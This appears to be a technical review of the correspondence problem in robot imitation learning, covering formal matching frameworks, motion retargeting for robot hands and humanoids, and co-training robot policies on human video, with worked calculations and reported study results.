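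In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe a demonstrator that moves from a starting state through a series of subgoals. The imitator's problem is to find and carry out actions of its own that lead from a corresponding starting state through corresponding subgoals. A subgoal can be any state that an observer picks out, such as the moment the lid comes loose, even if the demonstrator does not have it in mind.

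### What counts as a match

The mathematical version starts with two sets, X for the possible states of the demonstrator and his surroundings, and Y for those of the imitator. A correspondence consists of a relation Φ, which lists the states that correspond, and a relation Ψ, which lists the sequences of actions that correspond. They have to fit together:

if (x, y) ∈ Φ and (s, t) ∈ Ψ, then (x·s, y·t) ∈ Φ

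Here x·s is the state that results when the demonstrator starts in x and performs s. In words, corresponding actions that start from corresponding states must lead to corresponding states. The man's one long twist of the lid can correspond to the three short twists the gripper needs, provided the lid ends up equally loose. A correspondence can also be partial, so a robot without legs can still copy a wave of the arm.

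Two bodies usually allow many correspondences, and the imitator needs a way to rank its attempts. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn divide the demonstration into k pieces and add up an error over them:

D = Σᵢ d( (xᵢ, sᵢ), (yᵢ, tᵢ) )

where sᵢ is the demonstrator's i-th piece of behaviour, xᵢ is the state it leads to, and tᵢ and yᵢ are the imitator's equivalents.

The kind of imitation depends on d and k. If d compares only actions, the robot mimics the twist even when its gripper slips on the lid. If d compares only states, the robot can use any movement that brings the lid and jar into the right positions, which psychologists call emulation. The value of k sets how finely the robot must match the demonstration. With k = 1 only the end result counts, so the robot may pull the lid off without twisting, while with a large k it has to pass through every stage of the unscrewing.

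Later papers from the same group distinguish actions (changes in the joints), states (postures) and effects (changes in the position of the body or objects). *Imitation With ALICE* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002) illustrates the difference with a robot that learns from a house painter. The robot matches the painter's actions by copying each brush stroke, but to match the effect it has to cover the wall evenly, which it could attempt by throwing a bucket of paint at it. A measure that also counts paint on the windows and carpet would penalise throwing the paint.

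The same paper uses chess pieces as simple examples of different bodies, with a bishop or a knight imitating a queen. When the queen moves one square north, the bishop cannot reach that square because it always stays on squares of one colour. The knight can reach it, but only in three moves. The knight's imitation is perfect if judged by the end result, but poor if judged by the squares visited along the way.

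The two bodies alone do not determine which match is correct. If a teacher facing a pupil raises her left arm, the pupil can raise the left arm too, or the right arm as in a mirror. In experiments by Louis Herman, dolphins matched a person's waving forearms with their pectoral fins and the person's legs with their tails. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn caution that the experimenters who judged the match may see a correspondence that the dolphins are not aware of.

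### One reach with two different arms

A small calculation shows how far these choices can diverge. A person's upper arm is 30 cm long and the forearm, measured to the hand, is 25 cm. The arm moves in a flat plane with the shoulder at the origin. The upper arm points 30 degrees above the horizontal and the elbow bends a further 60, so the forearm points straight up and the hand is at

x = 30 cos 30° + 25 cos 90° = 26 cm

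y = 30 sin 30° + 25 sin 90° = 40 cm

The robot's arm has two 40 cm links. If the robot copies both angles, its hand ends up at (35, 60), about 22 cm from where the person's hand was, so it would miss a jar the person was reaching for.

To match the effect instead, the robot needs angles that put its own hand at (26, 40). The law of cosines gives the elbow:

cos(elbow) = (26² + 40² − 40² − 40²) / (2 · 40 · 40) = −0.29

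The elbow therefore bends by about 107 degrees. Because the links are equally long, the shoulder angle is the direction of the target (57 degrees) minus half the elbow angle, or about 4 degrees.

| What the robot matches | Shoulder | Elbow | Robot's hand | Distance from the person's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 30° | 60° | (35, 60) | 22 cm |
| Hand position | 4° | 107° | (26, 40) | 0 cm |
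| Hand position, elbow folded the other way | 110° | −107° | (26, 40) | 0 cm |

The robot now reaches the jar, but its posture looks nothing like the person's. Its forearm points about 20 degrees past vertical, so a glass that the person held upright would tilt in the robot's hand. An arm with two joints can put its hand in the right place but generally cannot also control the direction the hand points.

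Copying actions gives yet another result. If the person bends their elbow by 10 more degrees, their hand moves 4.4 cm. The same bend moves the robot's hand 7.0 cm because its forearm is longer.

Even "the same effect" is ambiguous when the objects start in different places. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues define several ways to match the movement of an object on a table. Suppose the man slides a jar from (10, 10) to (30, 10), where it stands 10 cm below a plate and 10 cm to the left of a glass. On the robot's table, the jar starts at (20, 15), the plate is at (10, 40) and the glass is at (20, 30).

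| Effect to match | Where the robot puts the jar |
|---|---|
| Same displacement, 20 cm to the right | (40, 15) |
| Same position on the table | (30, 10) |
| Same arrangement with the plate and glass | (10, 30) |

If the objects had started in the same places for the demonstrator and the robot, all the rules would have produced the same result, so here too the demonstrations need to vary the layout. Rotation involves a similar choice, since the robot can turn the jar by the same angle or leave it facing the same way. In this system, the researchers chose the rule in advance.

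### Correspondence matrices

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2007), in *Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation*, describe the match between two sets of joints with a table of weights. The demonstrator's joint angles form a row of numbers S, and a matrix C turns them into target angles for the imitator:

S* = S · C

The weight in row i and column j determines how strongly the demonstrator's joint i influences the imitator's joint j. In the arm example, the person's joint angles are S = (30, 60). The table applies different matrices to these angles, except in the one-to-many row, which uses a single angle of 40 degrees.

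| Correspondence | Rows of C | Target angles |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (30, 60) |
| Mirrored | (−1, 0), (0, −1) | (−30, −60) |
| Many-to-one | (1), (1) | (90) |
| One-to-many | (1, 0.5, 0.25) | (40, 20, 10) |

In the many-to-one case, the robot has only one joint, and adding the person's two angles makes its link point the same way as the person's forearm. The one-to-many weights come from a set-up where the person wore only three motion sensors, one on each hand and one at the waist. The system therefore had only one direction for each arm and had to spread it over the robot's shoulder, elbow and wrist. A matrix can also swap the left and right arms, and a column of zeros leaves one of the imitator's joints out of the match.

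The matrix also determines how to score an attempt:

μ = Σⱼ εⱼ | S*ⱼ − Sⱼ′ |

where Sⱼ′ is the imitator's actual angle at joint j, and εⱼ is 0 for joints left out of the match and 1 for the others. Putting changes in angle into the same formula gives a score for actions.

This method can work between very different bodies. In simulation, a person's arms and legs controlled the four legs of Sony's AIBO robot dog. With another matrix, the right arm controlled the dog's head and the left arm controlled its tail.

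However, a fixed matrix cannot reproduce the hand's position in every pose. Weights of 0.12 and 1.78 would turn the person's joint angles of (30, 60) into the (4, 107) that the robot needed. But if the person then straightens the elbow, the same weights straighten the robot's arm too, and its hand ends up about 39 cm from the person's. This happens because the relation between joint angles and hand position is curved, and a matrix can represent only proportional relations. The method also ignores joint limits, balance and the distribution of weight, so a robot that followed it exactly might fall over. The researchers wrote every matrix by hand and consider finding a suitable one to be among the hardest problems in imitation learning.

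### ALICE: building a library by trial

A robot can also look for corresponding actions by trying them out. ALICE (Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondence between Embodiments) builds a library that links what the demonstrator did to the best match found so far. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *Solving the Correspondence Problem Between Dissimilarly Embodied Robotic Arms*, tested it on simulated arms that draw a line with their tips. At every step, each joint turns 10 degrees one way, 10 degrees the other way or not at all. For each step of the demonstration, the imitator does the following:

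1. Look up the demonstrator's current action, posture and stretch of line in the library.
2. Generate a few random actions of its own (five in the main tests) and keep the one with the lowest error.
3. Compare this action with the best one in the library entry, if there is one.
4. Perform the better of the two, and update the entry if the new action is an improvement.

An arm with three joints has only 27 possible actions at each step, so random guessing soon finds a good one. Schaal's 30-joint humanoid would need a better way to choose actions to try. Alissandrakis and colleagues suggest inverse kinematics, which calculates joint angles from a desired hand position.

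They tested each of several settings in ten runs, showing the imitator the same closed pattern twenty times per run. Returning the imitator to its starting posture after each repetition reduced the error many times over. So did accepting library entries that matched the current situation to within 10% instead of exactly. Including the imitator's own posture in the lookup slowed learning, because a three-jointed arm has 36³ = 46,656 possible postures and rarely returns to the same one. The researchers expect that including posture would allow finer control after much longer practice.

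The choice of metric affected whether imitation was possible. One imitator began with links half as long as the demonstrator's, grew as it learned, and eventually drew the pattern successfully. Another arm shrank after learning the pattern. Its drawing broke down below a certain size and recovered as the arm grew back. Both were matching changes in joint angle, which an arm of any length can copy. When the researchers scored the drawn line instead, the results were very poor, because a half-sized arm's longest stroke is only half as long as the demonstrator's.

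A pattern could also be recovered after passing through a different body. An arm with two long links learned a pattern from an arm with three shorter ones, and its own drawing looked different. A second three-link arm learned from this altered version and reproduced the original perfectly. This cannot work for every pattern, because an arm with two joints has only 9 possible actions per step, while an arm with three has 27. Alissandrakis and colleagues present the result only as a proof of concept, and their simulation lets the arms pass through themselves.

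### Record mapping and embodiment mapping

The imitators in these simulations could read the demonstrator's joint angles directly. A robot that watches the man through a camera first has to estimate them. *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009) catalogues the ways engineers gather demonstrations. According to DSDwiki's summary, the survey describes the correspondence between teacher and robot with two mappings. The record mapping goes from what the teacher experienced to what the dataset contains, and the embodiment mapping goes from the dataset to what the robot would observe and do. Either can be an identity, meaning that it leaves the data unchanged.

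| How the man's demonstration reaches the dataset | Record mapping | Embodiment mapping |
|---|---|---|
| He drives the robot by teleoperation | Identity | Identity |
| The robot follows his movements and records its own | Needed | Identity |
| He wears a glove that measures his finger joints | Identity | Needed |
| A camera films him | Needed | Needed |

Hand guiding does not fit neatly into the table, because its recordings suit the robot's body but lack motor commands.

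Separating recording from conversion helps to locate errors. If the robot's fingers close 2 cm short of the lid, the camera software may have misjudged the distance to the man's hand, or the conversion to the robot's hand may be wrong. A better conversion cannot correct a bad recording unless it has some other source of information, such as the known position of the table.

### Retargeting as an optimisation

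Retargeting is the usual way to compute the embodiment mapping, and projects such as EgoScale rely on it to use the hands in human video. It turns the choice between matching angles and matching positions into a set of weights. For each frame, an algorithm looks for the robot joint angles q that minimise

E(q) = Σᵢ wᵢ ‖pᵢ − fᵢ(q)‖² + Σᵢ uᵢ ‖Rᵢ ⊖ Gᵢ(q)‖² + λ ‖q − q′‖²

subject to q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max

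In the first term, pᵢ is the position of a human body part, scaled to the robot's size, and fᵢ(q) is the position of the matching robot part. The second term compares their orientations, where Rᵢ ⊖ Gᵢ(q) is the rotation that would align them. The third keeps the motion smooth by penalising changes from the previous frame's angles q′. The last line contains the robot's joint limits.

With all the weight on the hand's position, the solution for the two-link robot arm is still 4 and 107 degrees. The smoothness term now determines which of the two ways of folding the elbow the algorithm uses, because switching from one to the other would be a large jump. If the robot's elbow could bend only 90 degrees, the best solution would be 12 and 90 degrees, which puts the hand about 9 cm too far out. The algorithm always returns the best compromise it finds, even if the hand misses the jar.

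Pei divides the embodiment gap into differences in morphology, observation, dynamics, timing and the meaning of each action. Retargeting deals mainly with morphology. It does not correct for a camera in a different place, a weak motor or a slow control loop, and some motions remain infeasible even after retargeting.

### Retargeting hands

For hands, the input is usually a set of keypoints, such as the fingertips and knuckles. The robot hand may have far fewer independent movements than the human hand. One widely used design in Pei's survey has 12 joints, but its motors can move only 6 of them independently, so its fingers cannot match every human posture.

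*CARD* (2026) compares its own method with earlier ones that match either fingertip positions or key vectors. A key vector runs between two points on the hand, for instance from the thumb tip to the tip of the index finger. A typical objective of this kind is

E(q) = Σᵢ ‖α vᵢ − rᵢ(q)‖² + λ ‖q − q′‖²

where vᵢ is a key vector on the human hand, rᵢ(q) is the same vector on the robot's hand, and α is a scale. If the robot's hand is one and a half times as large as the man's, α = 1.5 seems natural. But when his thumb and finger grip a lid 6 cm wide, the robot's fingertips stop 9 cm apart and never touch it. With α = 1 they would fit the lid, although the large hand would then make rather cramped gestures elsewhere.

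The formula also treats an error of 5 mm in mid-air the same as an error of 5 mm at the lid, where it decides whether the robot holds anything. Newer methods therefore add information about contact. In its simplest form, the extra term is

γ Σ ‖o_c − r_c(q)‖²

where o_c is a point on the object that the person touched, r_c(q) is the matching point on the robot's hand, and the sum covers only contacts that exist in that frame.

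Contact is still easy to lose. *CARD* measured how often the robot's hand touched the object in selected contact frames. On GRAB, a dataset of people handling objects, its method achieved contact in 43% of those frames, compared with 22.5% for ReGrind, a contact-preserving method that also receives the object's exact shape. With CARD's method, the fingers still sank into the object, typically by 7.96 mm at the deepest point, the lowest figure among the methods compared.

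The quality of the recording seems to matter a great deal. The same method kept 89% of contacts measured with a tactile glove, 76% with motion capture and 61% with video. In GRAB, the researchers calculated contacts from how close the hand was to the object, so some of the "lost" contacts may never have happened. The clips also differ in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the sensor.

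*TopoRetarget* (2026) reports a maximum penetration of the finger into the object of 1.07 mm for its own method and 1.15 to 22.22 mm for four others. The best of these nearly matched it. Other common failures were contacts that drifted to a different part of the object, contacts on the wrong part of the finger and unnatural joint positions. The 1.07 mm figure cannot be compared with *CARD*'s 7.96 mm because the data and measures differ.

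A retargeted pose that looks good may also fail once the fingers start to press. *Morphometric Imitation* (2026) therefore scores a simulated hand's final grasp after a policy has tried to reach that pose. A robot finger counts as touching if it comes within 5 mm of the right place. That tolerance is loose for a firm grip, but with a stricter one, the scores might mostly reflect errors in the recording of the human hand.

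*TouchBridge* (2026) tests more directly whether lost contact harms a policy. It retargeted the same 60 human demonstrations per task with different methods, then fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model, on each version with identical settings. Removing either of the two parts of its method that use touch lowered average success on the real robot, and removing both lowered it most. Since only the retargeting differed, the drop must come from that or from chance variation between runs.

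### Retargeting whole bodies

A humanoid robot has to keep its balance while matching a human pose. Engineers usually retarget a recorded human motion to the robot's body, then use reinforcement learning in simulation to train a policy that follows the retargeted motion without falling.

Simply copying the person's joint rotations often leaves the robot floating, sliding or with its feet in the floor, because its legs and torso have different proportions. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, attribute most of the artefacts in later methods to the way these scale the human motion. Their own method, GMR, computes the target for each body part as

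target = s_b (p_b − p_root) + s_root · p_root

where p_b is the position of the part, p_root is the position of the body's root (roughly the pelvis), and s_b and s_root are scales adjusted for the person's height. Suppose one foot stands still while the pelvis moves forward by 10 cm. With a scale of 0.8 for the leg and 1 for the root, the foot's target moves forward by 2 cm, and the robot slides a foot that should be planted. With 0.8 for both, the target stays still.

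GMR then solves the optimisation in two stages. It first matches the orientations of all the main body parts but the positions of only the hands and feet. It then matches the positions of all the parts, starting from that pose. This makes the algorithm less likely to settle on a poor compromise.

Araújo and colleagues compared GMR with two open methods, PHC and ProtoMotions, and with motions that the robot maker Unitree had retargeted by an unpublished method. They used 21 motions, including walks, kicks and dances, and trained a separate policy for each motion and method on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. For 14 of the motions, nearly every policy succeeded regardless of the retargeting method. For several of the others, failure coincided with a specific artefact. The table gives success rates over 100 runs in a second simulator, which also reproduced the noise and delays of the real control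 software.

| Motion | Artefact | Success with the artefact | Success with the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dance 1 | Body below the ground (PHC) | 0% | 100% |
| Run, stop and go | Legs pass through each other (ProtoMotions) | 26% | 74–100% |
| Dance 5 | Sudden jumps in the waist angle (GMR) | 51% | 100% |

In one case, the body was 60 cm below the ground. The comparison method may be partly responsible. PHC's height correction had left the robot floating by 30 cm or more in some clips, so the researchers replaced it with a shift based on the average height of the lowest body part. Because this shift uses an average, it can easily leave some frames below the floor.

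The first frame of a motion also had a large effect on success rates. For one turning motion, the policy trained on PHC data succeeded in 14% of runs and the one trained on Unitree's data in 47%. When the reference started 49 frames later, both reached 100%. Some apparent retargeting failures therefore result only from awkward starting poses.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *PHUMA*, add terms for the robot's physical limits. Their starting point is a method called SINK, which reshapes a model of the human body to the robot's proportions before it matches the pose. Their extension, PhySINK, penalises joint angles and speeds above 98% of the robot's limits. It also adds two terms for the feet:

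w₁ Σ c · z² + w₂ Σ c · |v|

Here z is the height of a part of the foot above the ground, v is its horizontal velocity, and c measures how firmly that part touched the ground in the human motion. While the person's foot is planted, the robot's foot should stay at ground level and not slide. Once the person lifts the foot, c falls to zero and both penalties disappear.

The next table shows the share of frames that met each criterion, and then the success of policies trained on each method's data. "IK" is a standard inverse kinematics solver. A frame has a close pose if the robot's joints are within 10 cm of the human's and its limbs are within 10 degrees.

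| Method | Close pose | No floating | No ground penetration | No skating | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IK | 27.6% | 55.6% | 47.8% | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| GMR | 56.3% | 14.7% | 100.0% | 67.7% | 61.7% |
| SINK | 94.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% | 55.4% | 76.2% |
| PhySINK | 94.8% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 79.5% |

GMR scores perfectly for penetration but poorly for floating because it shifts each clip vertically until the lowest point touches the floor. If a foot dips 5 cm too low in a single frame, the shift lifts the robot by 5 cm in all the other frames too.

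Matching the human's pose closely seems to matter more to the policy than clean ground contact. SINK puts the feet through the floor in most contact frames, but its policy did 14.5 percentage points better than GMR's. PhySINK removed nearly all of that penetration and gained only another 3.3 points. A likely reason is that the simulated floor is solid, so a policy learns to stand on it whatever the reference shows, but nothing in the simulation corrects a pose that retargeting has distorted. This is an inference from four methods that differ in several ways, and Lee and colleagues measured the artefacts on a broader set of motions than the motion-capture data they used to train these policies.

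Errors in the recording can be more damaging. Software that reconstructs motion from internet video often misjudges where the body is in space, so the body floats or sinks even before retargeting. A policy trained on 231 hours of such motions succeeded in 50.6% of tests. Lee and colleagues then filtered out clips that were jerky, off balance or not properly in contact with the ground, and a policy trained on the remaining 62 hours succeeded in 87.0%. They used SINK in both cases, so the improvement came from the choice of recordings. It is much larger than the 3.3 points that PhySINK added on clean motion-capture data.

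PhySINK handles only flat ground and does not cover sitting, climbing or carrying things. *OmniRetarget* (2025) addresses these cases with an interaction mesh, a network that links points on the body to points on the terrain and objects. It tries to preserve the spatial relations in the mesh during retargeting, so that a hand on a box stays on the box when the body changes size. The resulting policies, trained with only five reward terms, had a real G1 do parkour and move objects in sequences of up to 30 seconds. The same mesh can be used to adapt one demonstration to other robots, terrains and arrangements of objects.

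Another approach is to simulate physics during retargeting, as *ReActor* (2026) does. In its tests, GMR and *OmniRetarget* both produced motions in which parts of the robot's body passed through each other, but *ReActor* did not. Its motions still had some floating and sliding, because the method does not force the robot's feet to touch the ground exactly when the person's did.

The artefact figures in these studies are hard to compare. *ReActor* counts the frames in which a foot is more than 1 cm below the ground, while *Human2Humanoid* (2026) reports the average depth. *Human2Humanoid* also uses one fixed policy to follow the motions from every method. This removes differences in training but could favour motions similar to those the policy was trained on.

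A retargeting method can also have a high success rate but match the person's motion poorly. The policy succeeds when it stays close to the retargeted motion, so a method could score well by turning a difficult kick into an easy one. Araújo and colleagues tested for this by showing 20 people short clips of the human motion next to two retargeted versions. The participants found GMR closer to the original than PHC or ProtoMotions, and Unitree's version slightly closer still. This test is reasonable for dancing, where the look of the movement is the aim, but when the task is opening a jar, viewers could find a motion just as faithful even if the hand stops 1 cm short of the lid.

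## Training one policy on human and robot data

Retargeting converts human motion into robot motion before training starts. Co-training trains one policy on human and robot data together, so the policy has to learn part of that conversion itself. Researchers hope that a few robot demonstrations can teach precise control while cheap human video adds new kitchens, objects and tasks.

Each training step usually takes a batch of examples from both sources and adds the two losses:

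L = L_robot + L_human

The batch sizes determine how much weight each dataset gets in training. Suppose the human dataset has nine times as many frames as the robot dataset. If the algorithm samples from the combined pool, the robot data gets a tenth of the weight. With equal-sized batches from each dataset, it gets half, so each robot frame counts nine times as much as each human frame. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses equal batches to give the robot data more influence.

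### Describing human and robot actions in the same way

Human and robot actions need a common format. Co-training studies mostly use the movement of the hand or gripper through space, because joint angles are hard to estimate from video of a person. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues compute a single pose from the palm, middle finger and ring finger and treat it as the person's end effector. Li, Prakash and colleagues use the base joint of the middle finger, which matched the robot's points of contact better than the wrist did.

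A head-mounted camera moves with the person and distorts these measurements. Suppose the man's hand is 30 cm in front of the camera. Half a second later he has leaned in by 5 cm, and his hand is 35 cm from the camera. The hand seems to have moved 5 cm, but it has moved 10 cm through the room. The remedy is to express every later position relative to where the camera was at the start:

aᵢ = C₀⁻¹ Cᵢ pᵢ

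Here pᵢ is the hand's pose relative to the camera at step i, Cᵢ is the camera's pose in the room at that step, and C₀ is its pose at the start. In the example this gives 5 + 35 = 40 cm. Kareer and colleagues also subtract the hand's starting pose, which leaves "10 cm forward", and *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does the same. A gripper that moves from 50 to 60 cm in front of the robot's camera has then made the same movement.

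People also work faster than teleoperated robots, so *EGOWAM* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) matches one second of human motion with 1.5 seconds of robot motion and resamples each to 100 steps.

Kareer and colleagues record no grip data for people, because it is hard to tell from video how far a hand is open while it holds something. The policy therefore learns when to open and close the gripper from robot data only. For the jar, it could learn the path of the twist from human video, but not when to let go of the lid and grip it again.

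Leaving finger motion out of training seems to hurt performance more when the robot has fingers. Zheng and colleagues use a robot hand with 22 joints and retarget the person's finger motion to it. When they pretrained on wrist motion alone, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Predicting fingertip positions worked better on some tasks, but small errors led to implausible joint angles.

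Human data also lacks joint readings, so Zheng and colleagues use a placeholder that the network learns during training. Kareer and colleagues had people wear small wrist cameras to match those on the robot's arms, and this helped with two of four tasks.

The studies differ most in how much of the network humans and robots share. Kareer and colleagues treat the human as another robot and train on both kinds of data in the same way. Zheng and colleagues use nearly the same network for both, with small separate adapters for each robot's joint readings and hand commands. Li, Prakash and colleagues use one image encoder and central network for both, but give humans and robots separate encoders and decoders for actions and joint readings.

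They argue for separating the network's internal descriptions of human and robot data. Suppose the network gives a jar the same internal description z whether a human hand or a gripper is reaching for it. A shared decoder g that gives only one action for each description must then output the same action g(z) for both. If the human grips the lid from the side and the gripper has to come from above, that action is wrong for at least one of them. A decoder that can represent several actions avoids this contradiction, but the robot might then choose the human's action.

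### Physical Intelligence: human data after robot pretraining

Kareer and colleagues, most of them at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, started with π0.5, a vision-language-action model already trained on many robots, rooms and tasks. They fine-tuned it on an even mix of human data and data from the most similar robot task. Each test included something that only the human data covered: the room in the spice rack and dresser tests, the objects in the table-clearing test (which they call bussing), and sorting by colour in the egg test.

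The table shows the results with and without the human data, and how often the robot tried to do the wrong thing or made mistakes doing the right one. The first two results are success rates, the third is the share of items correctly placed, and the last is sorting accuracy.

| Task | Robot data only | With human data | Attempted the wrong thing | Fumbled the right thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | 32% | 71% | 39% → 6% | 29% → 23% |
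| Dresser | 25% | 50% | 62% → 23% | 12% → 26% |
| Clearing a table | 53% | 63% | 39% → 13% | 61% → 65% |
| Sorting eggs | 57% | 78% | 52% → 50% | 43% → 15% |

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), Physical Intelligence's own summary, describes the overall improvement as roughly twofold, which matches the results for the first two tasks but not for table clearing. With 20 to 40 trials per experiment, the standard error of the dresser difference is about 10 to 15 percentage points, so that gain is less certain than the one for the spice rack.

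In the first three tasks, the human data mainly helped the robot learn what to do and had little consistent effect on how well it moved. Fumbles on the dresser task increased, perhaps because the robot now got far enough to fumble. The egg task was an odd exception, because fumbles fell sharply while the rate of wrong attempts hardly changed, even though sorting accuracy improved. This rate may not reflect the better sorting because each trial has twelve eggs, and one egg in the wrong carton is enough to count as a wrong attempt.

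Kareer and colleagues' main claim is that the benefit of human data depends on how diverse the pretraining is. They repeated the experiment with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in the target robots' data, and with one also pretrained on data from other kinds of robot. Human data brought no benefit at 0% and 25%, and on the dresser task it may have done harm up to 50%. Gains became large from 75%, and data from other robots increased them further. The egg task is the most convincing evidence, because more pretraining soon stopped helping the policy trained without human data but kept helping the policy trained with it.

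Human data had much the same effect as data from a different robot. For the table-clearing task, Kareer and colleagues also tried 7.45 hours of demonstrations from another type of robot arm. Both these and the human data helped, but less than data from the target robot. On the egg and dresser tasks, human data helped almost as much as data from the target robot.

The recordings were much more controlled than everyday video. People repeated each task for three to five hours in total and were told to keep their hands in view. Reviewers then rejected about 10% of the episodes because the person had not followed the prescribed strategy or a hand had left the picture. An episode in which someone stopped to wipe their brow would probably have been rejected for both reasons. The study therefore barely tests whether a policy can ignore incidental behaviour, though it does test whether one can learn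 from a different body.

### EgoScale: 20,000 hours of human video

Zheng and colleagues increased the amount of human data instead. They used 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, mostly of people doing ordinary activities in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated their hand and head movements, with considerable noise. Of the total, 829 hours came from a dataset with more accurate tracking.

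The full recipe has three stages:

1. Train a vision-language-action model on the human video alone.
2. Co-train it on about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data, covering 344 tabletop tasks. Both use the same camera set-up and motion-capture equipment.
3. Fine-tune it on robot demonstrations of one task, usually 100 of them.

They trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured how well each predicted hand movements in new human videos. The squared error closely followed

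L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a squared error of about −0.006 at 20,000 hours, and a squared error cannot be negative. Rounding of the coefficients doesn't explain this. The formula makes sense if D counts thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

Under this law, each doubling of the data reduces the error by about 0.002. Zheng and colleagues see no evidence of diminishing returns per doubling, but each added hour helps less than the one before. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours brings the same improvement as going from 1,000 to 2,000 and takes ten times as much extra video. The line also has to flatten eventually, since it would otherwise reach zero error at roughly 3 million hours.

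Average task completion on a real robot, which gives credit for partial progress, also rose, from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000. The tasks included unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. For this comparison, Zheng and colleagues skipped the second stage but kept the third, so every policy still learned each task from robot demonstrations. The result shows that human video can help a policy learn much more from those demonstrations, but not that it can replace them.

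The small aligned dataset mattered most when robot demonstrations were scarce. With one robot demonstration and 100 matched human demonstrations, the full recipe scored 0.88 on folding a shirt. It scored 0.55 on unscrewing bottles, with the same amount of data for each of three bottles. Policies failed when their training omitted either of the first two stages.

The first stage also trains the model on any scratching, waiting and fidgeting in the videos. The last stage probably hides most of this behaviour, because training ends with deliberate demonstrations of the task. It is unclear how much incidental behaviour would survive without that stage.

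### Natural cooking videos

Li, Prakash and colleagues tested a case closer to ordinary internet video. They took 532 videos of people cooking, not staged to suit a robot, and combined the head camera with four or five external cameras to locate the right hand accurately. This produced 28 hours of usable data. The robot's six tasks, which included stacking, pouring and handling a book, did not match the cooking videos.

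The policy learned each task from 50 robot demonstrations in each of 3, 5 or 10 environments, where an environment is one combination of object and background. Tests used four new environments.

| Training environments | Robot data only | With cooking videos |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

A policy trained on 28 hours of cooking videos and robot data from five environments performed as well as one trained only on robot data from ten, so the videos replaced about 250 robot demonstrations per task. The benefit shrank as robot data increased.

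The next table shows what happened with three training environments when the researchers changed one part of the method. (They give the full method as 41.5% here, a small discrepancy with the figure above.)

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.5% |
| Hand positions estimated from the head camera alone | 24.7% |
| 145 hours of laboratory video in place of the cooking videos | 19.4% |
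| Shared action encoders and decoders | 17.5% |
| Each image compressed to a single vector | 14.7% |
| No human video | 12.0% |

Sharing the encoders and decoders removed most of the benefit. The remaining gain of 5.5 points over robot data alone is well within the margin of error. Compressing the image lowered performance by a similar amount, and Li, Prakash and colleagues suggest that the full image lets the policy use different visual information for each body. Results varied widely across the six tasks in these averages. On the book task, for example, the shared version reached 20.0% and the separate version 23.0%.

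Accurate hand positions also mattered. Estimates from the head camera alone got the shape of the hand roughly right but placed its joints nearly 19 cm from their true positions on average, probably because distance is hard to judge from one camera. To isolate the effect of these errors, the researchers added artificial errors to the accurate positions on two tasks. Average success fell from 48.3% to 30.0% when the added errors were half the typical size, and to 20.0% when they were the full size.

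Even the apparent size of objects affected performance. A jar looks larger through a lens with a longer focal length, so the researchers undistorted the human video and moved the robot's camera until objects appeared similar in size in both. On a spatula task, a severe mismatch in scale reduced the success rate to 25.0%, about the same as with no human video (26.2%).

Li, Prakash and colleagues argue that the policy learned how to move from the cooks, not only how to recognise objects. On five of the six tasks, all the failures they examined in the policy trained only on robot data were near misses of a few centimetres, and adding human video prevented many of them. But they examined only environments where the human video had clearly helped. A policy that judged the position of a handle more accurately would also have fewer near misses, even if it had learned no new movement.

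### Predicting what happens to the scene

Another way to use human video is to pay less attention to the person's movements and more to their effects. A lid comes off a jar in much the same way whoever turns it. Li, Yin and colleagues therefore add a second output to the policy, which predicts how the scene will change over the next second or so:

L = L_action + L_world

Both terms use human and robot data. The prediction forces the shared part of the network to represent what is happening to the jar. The second output is not needed after training, so the robot runs as fast as before. Unlike a latent action model, this method doesn't infer substitutes for missing actions.

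They compared three prediction targets: the future image itself, the output of DINO, and 3D flow. DINO is a pretrained image network whose features depend less on exact colours and textures. 3D flow is the distance and direction in which each visible point moves. They subtracted the camera's motion from the flow, so when the man turns his head, the table stays still and only his hand and the jar move.

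The tests used three tasks for a two-armed robot: placing a cup on a saucer, folding a T-shirt, and opening a bag and filling it with groceries. On the first two tasks, co-training on actions alone produced a worse policy than training on robot data alone. People tended to hold the cup sideways, but the gripper had to take it from the front, and the policy copied movements that the robot could not carry out. Only the grocery task benefited, because people and robots pick up and put down objects in similar ways.

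Adding scene prediction made the same human data helpful, provided the target was DINO features or flow. On the cup task in familiar conditions, policies predicting either of these had success rates of 70% to 90%, compared with 45% to 50% for those predicting images. Flow worked best in familiar conditions, while DINO features had the best average with new objects and scenes.

Two further experiments changed how the demonstrator behaved. On the cup task, the demonstrator imitated the robot's viewpoint and way of grasping, and co-training on actions alone did better than a policy trained only on robot data. On the grocery task, the demonstrator picked things up in an unusual way and moved their head more, and the same method did worse than the robot-only policy. The policy with flow prediction did better than the robot-only policy in both experiments.

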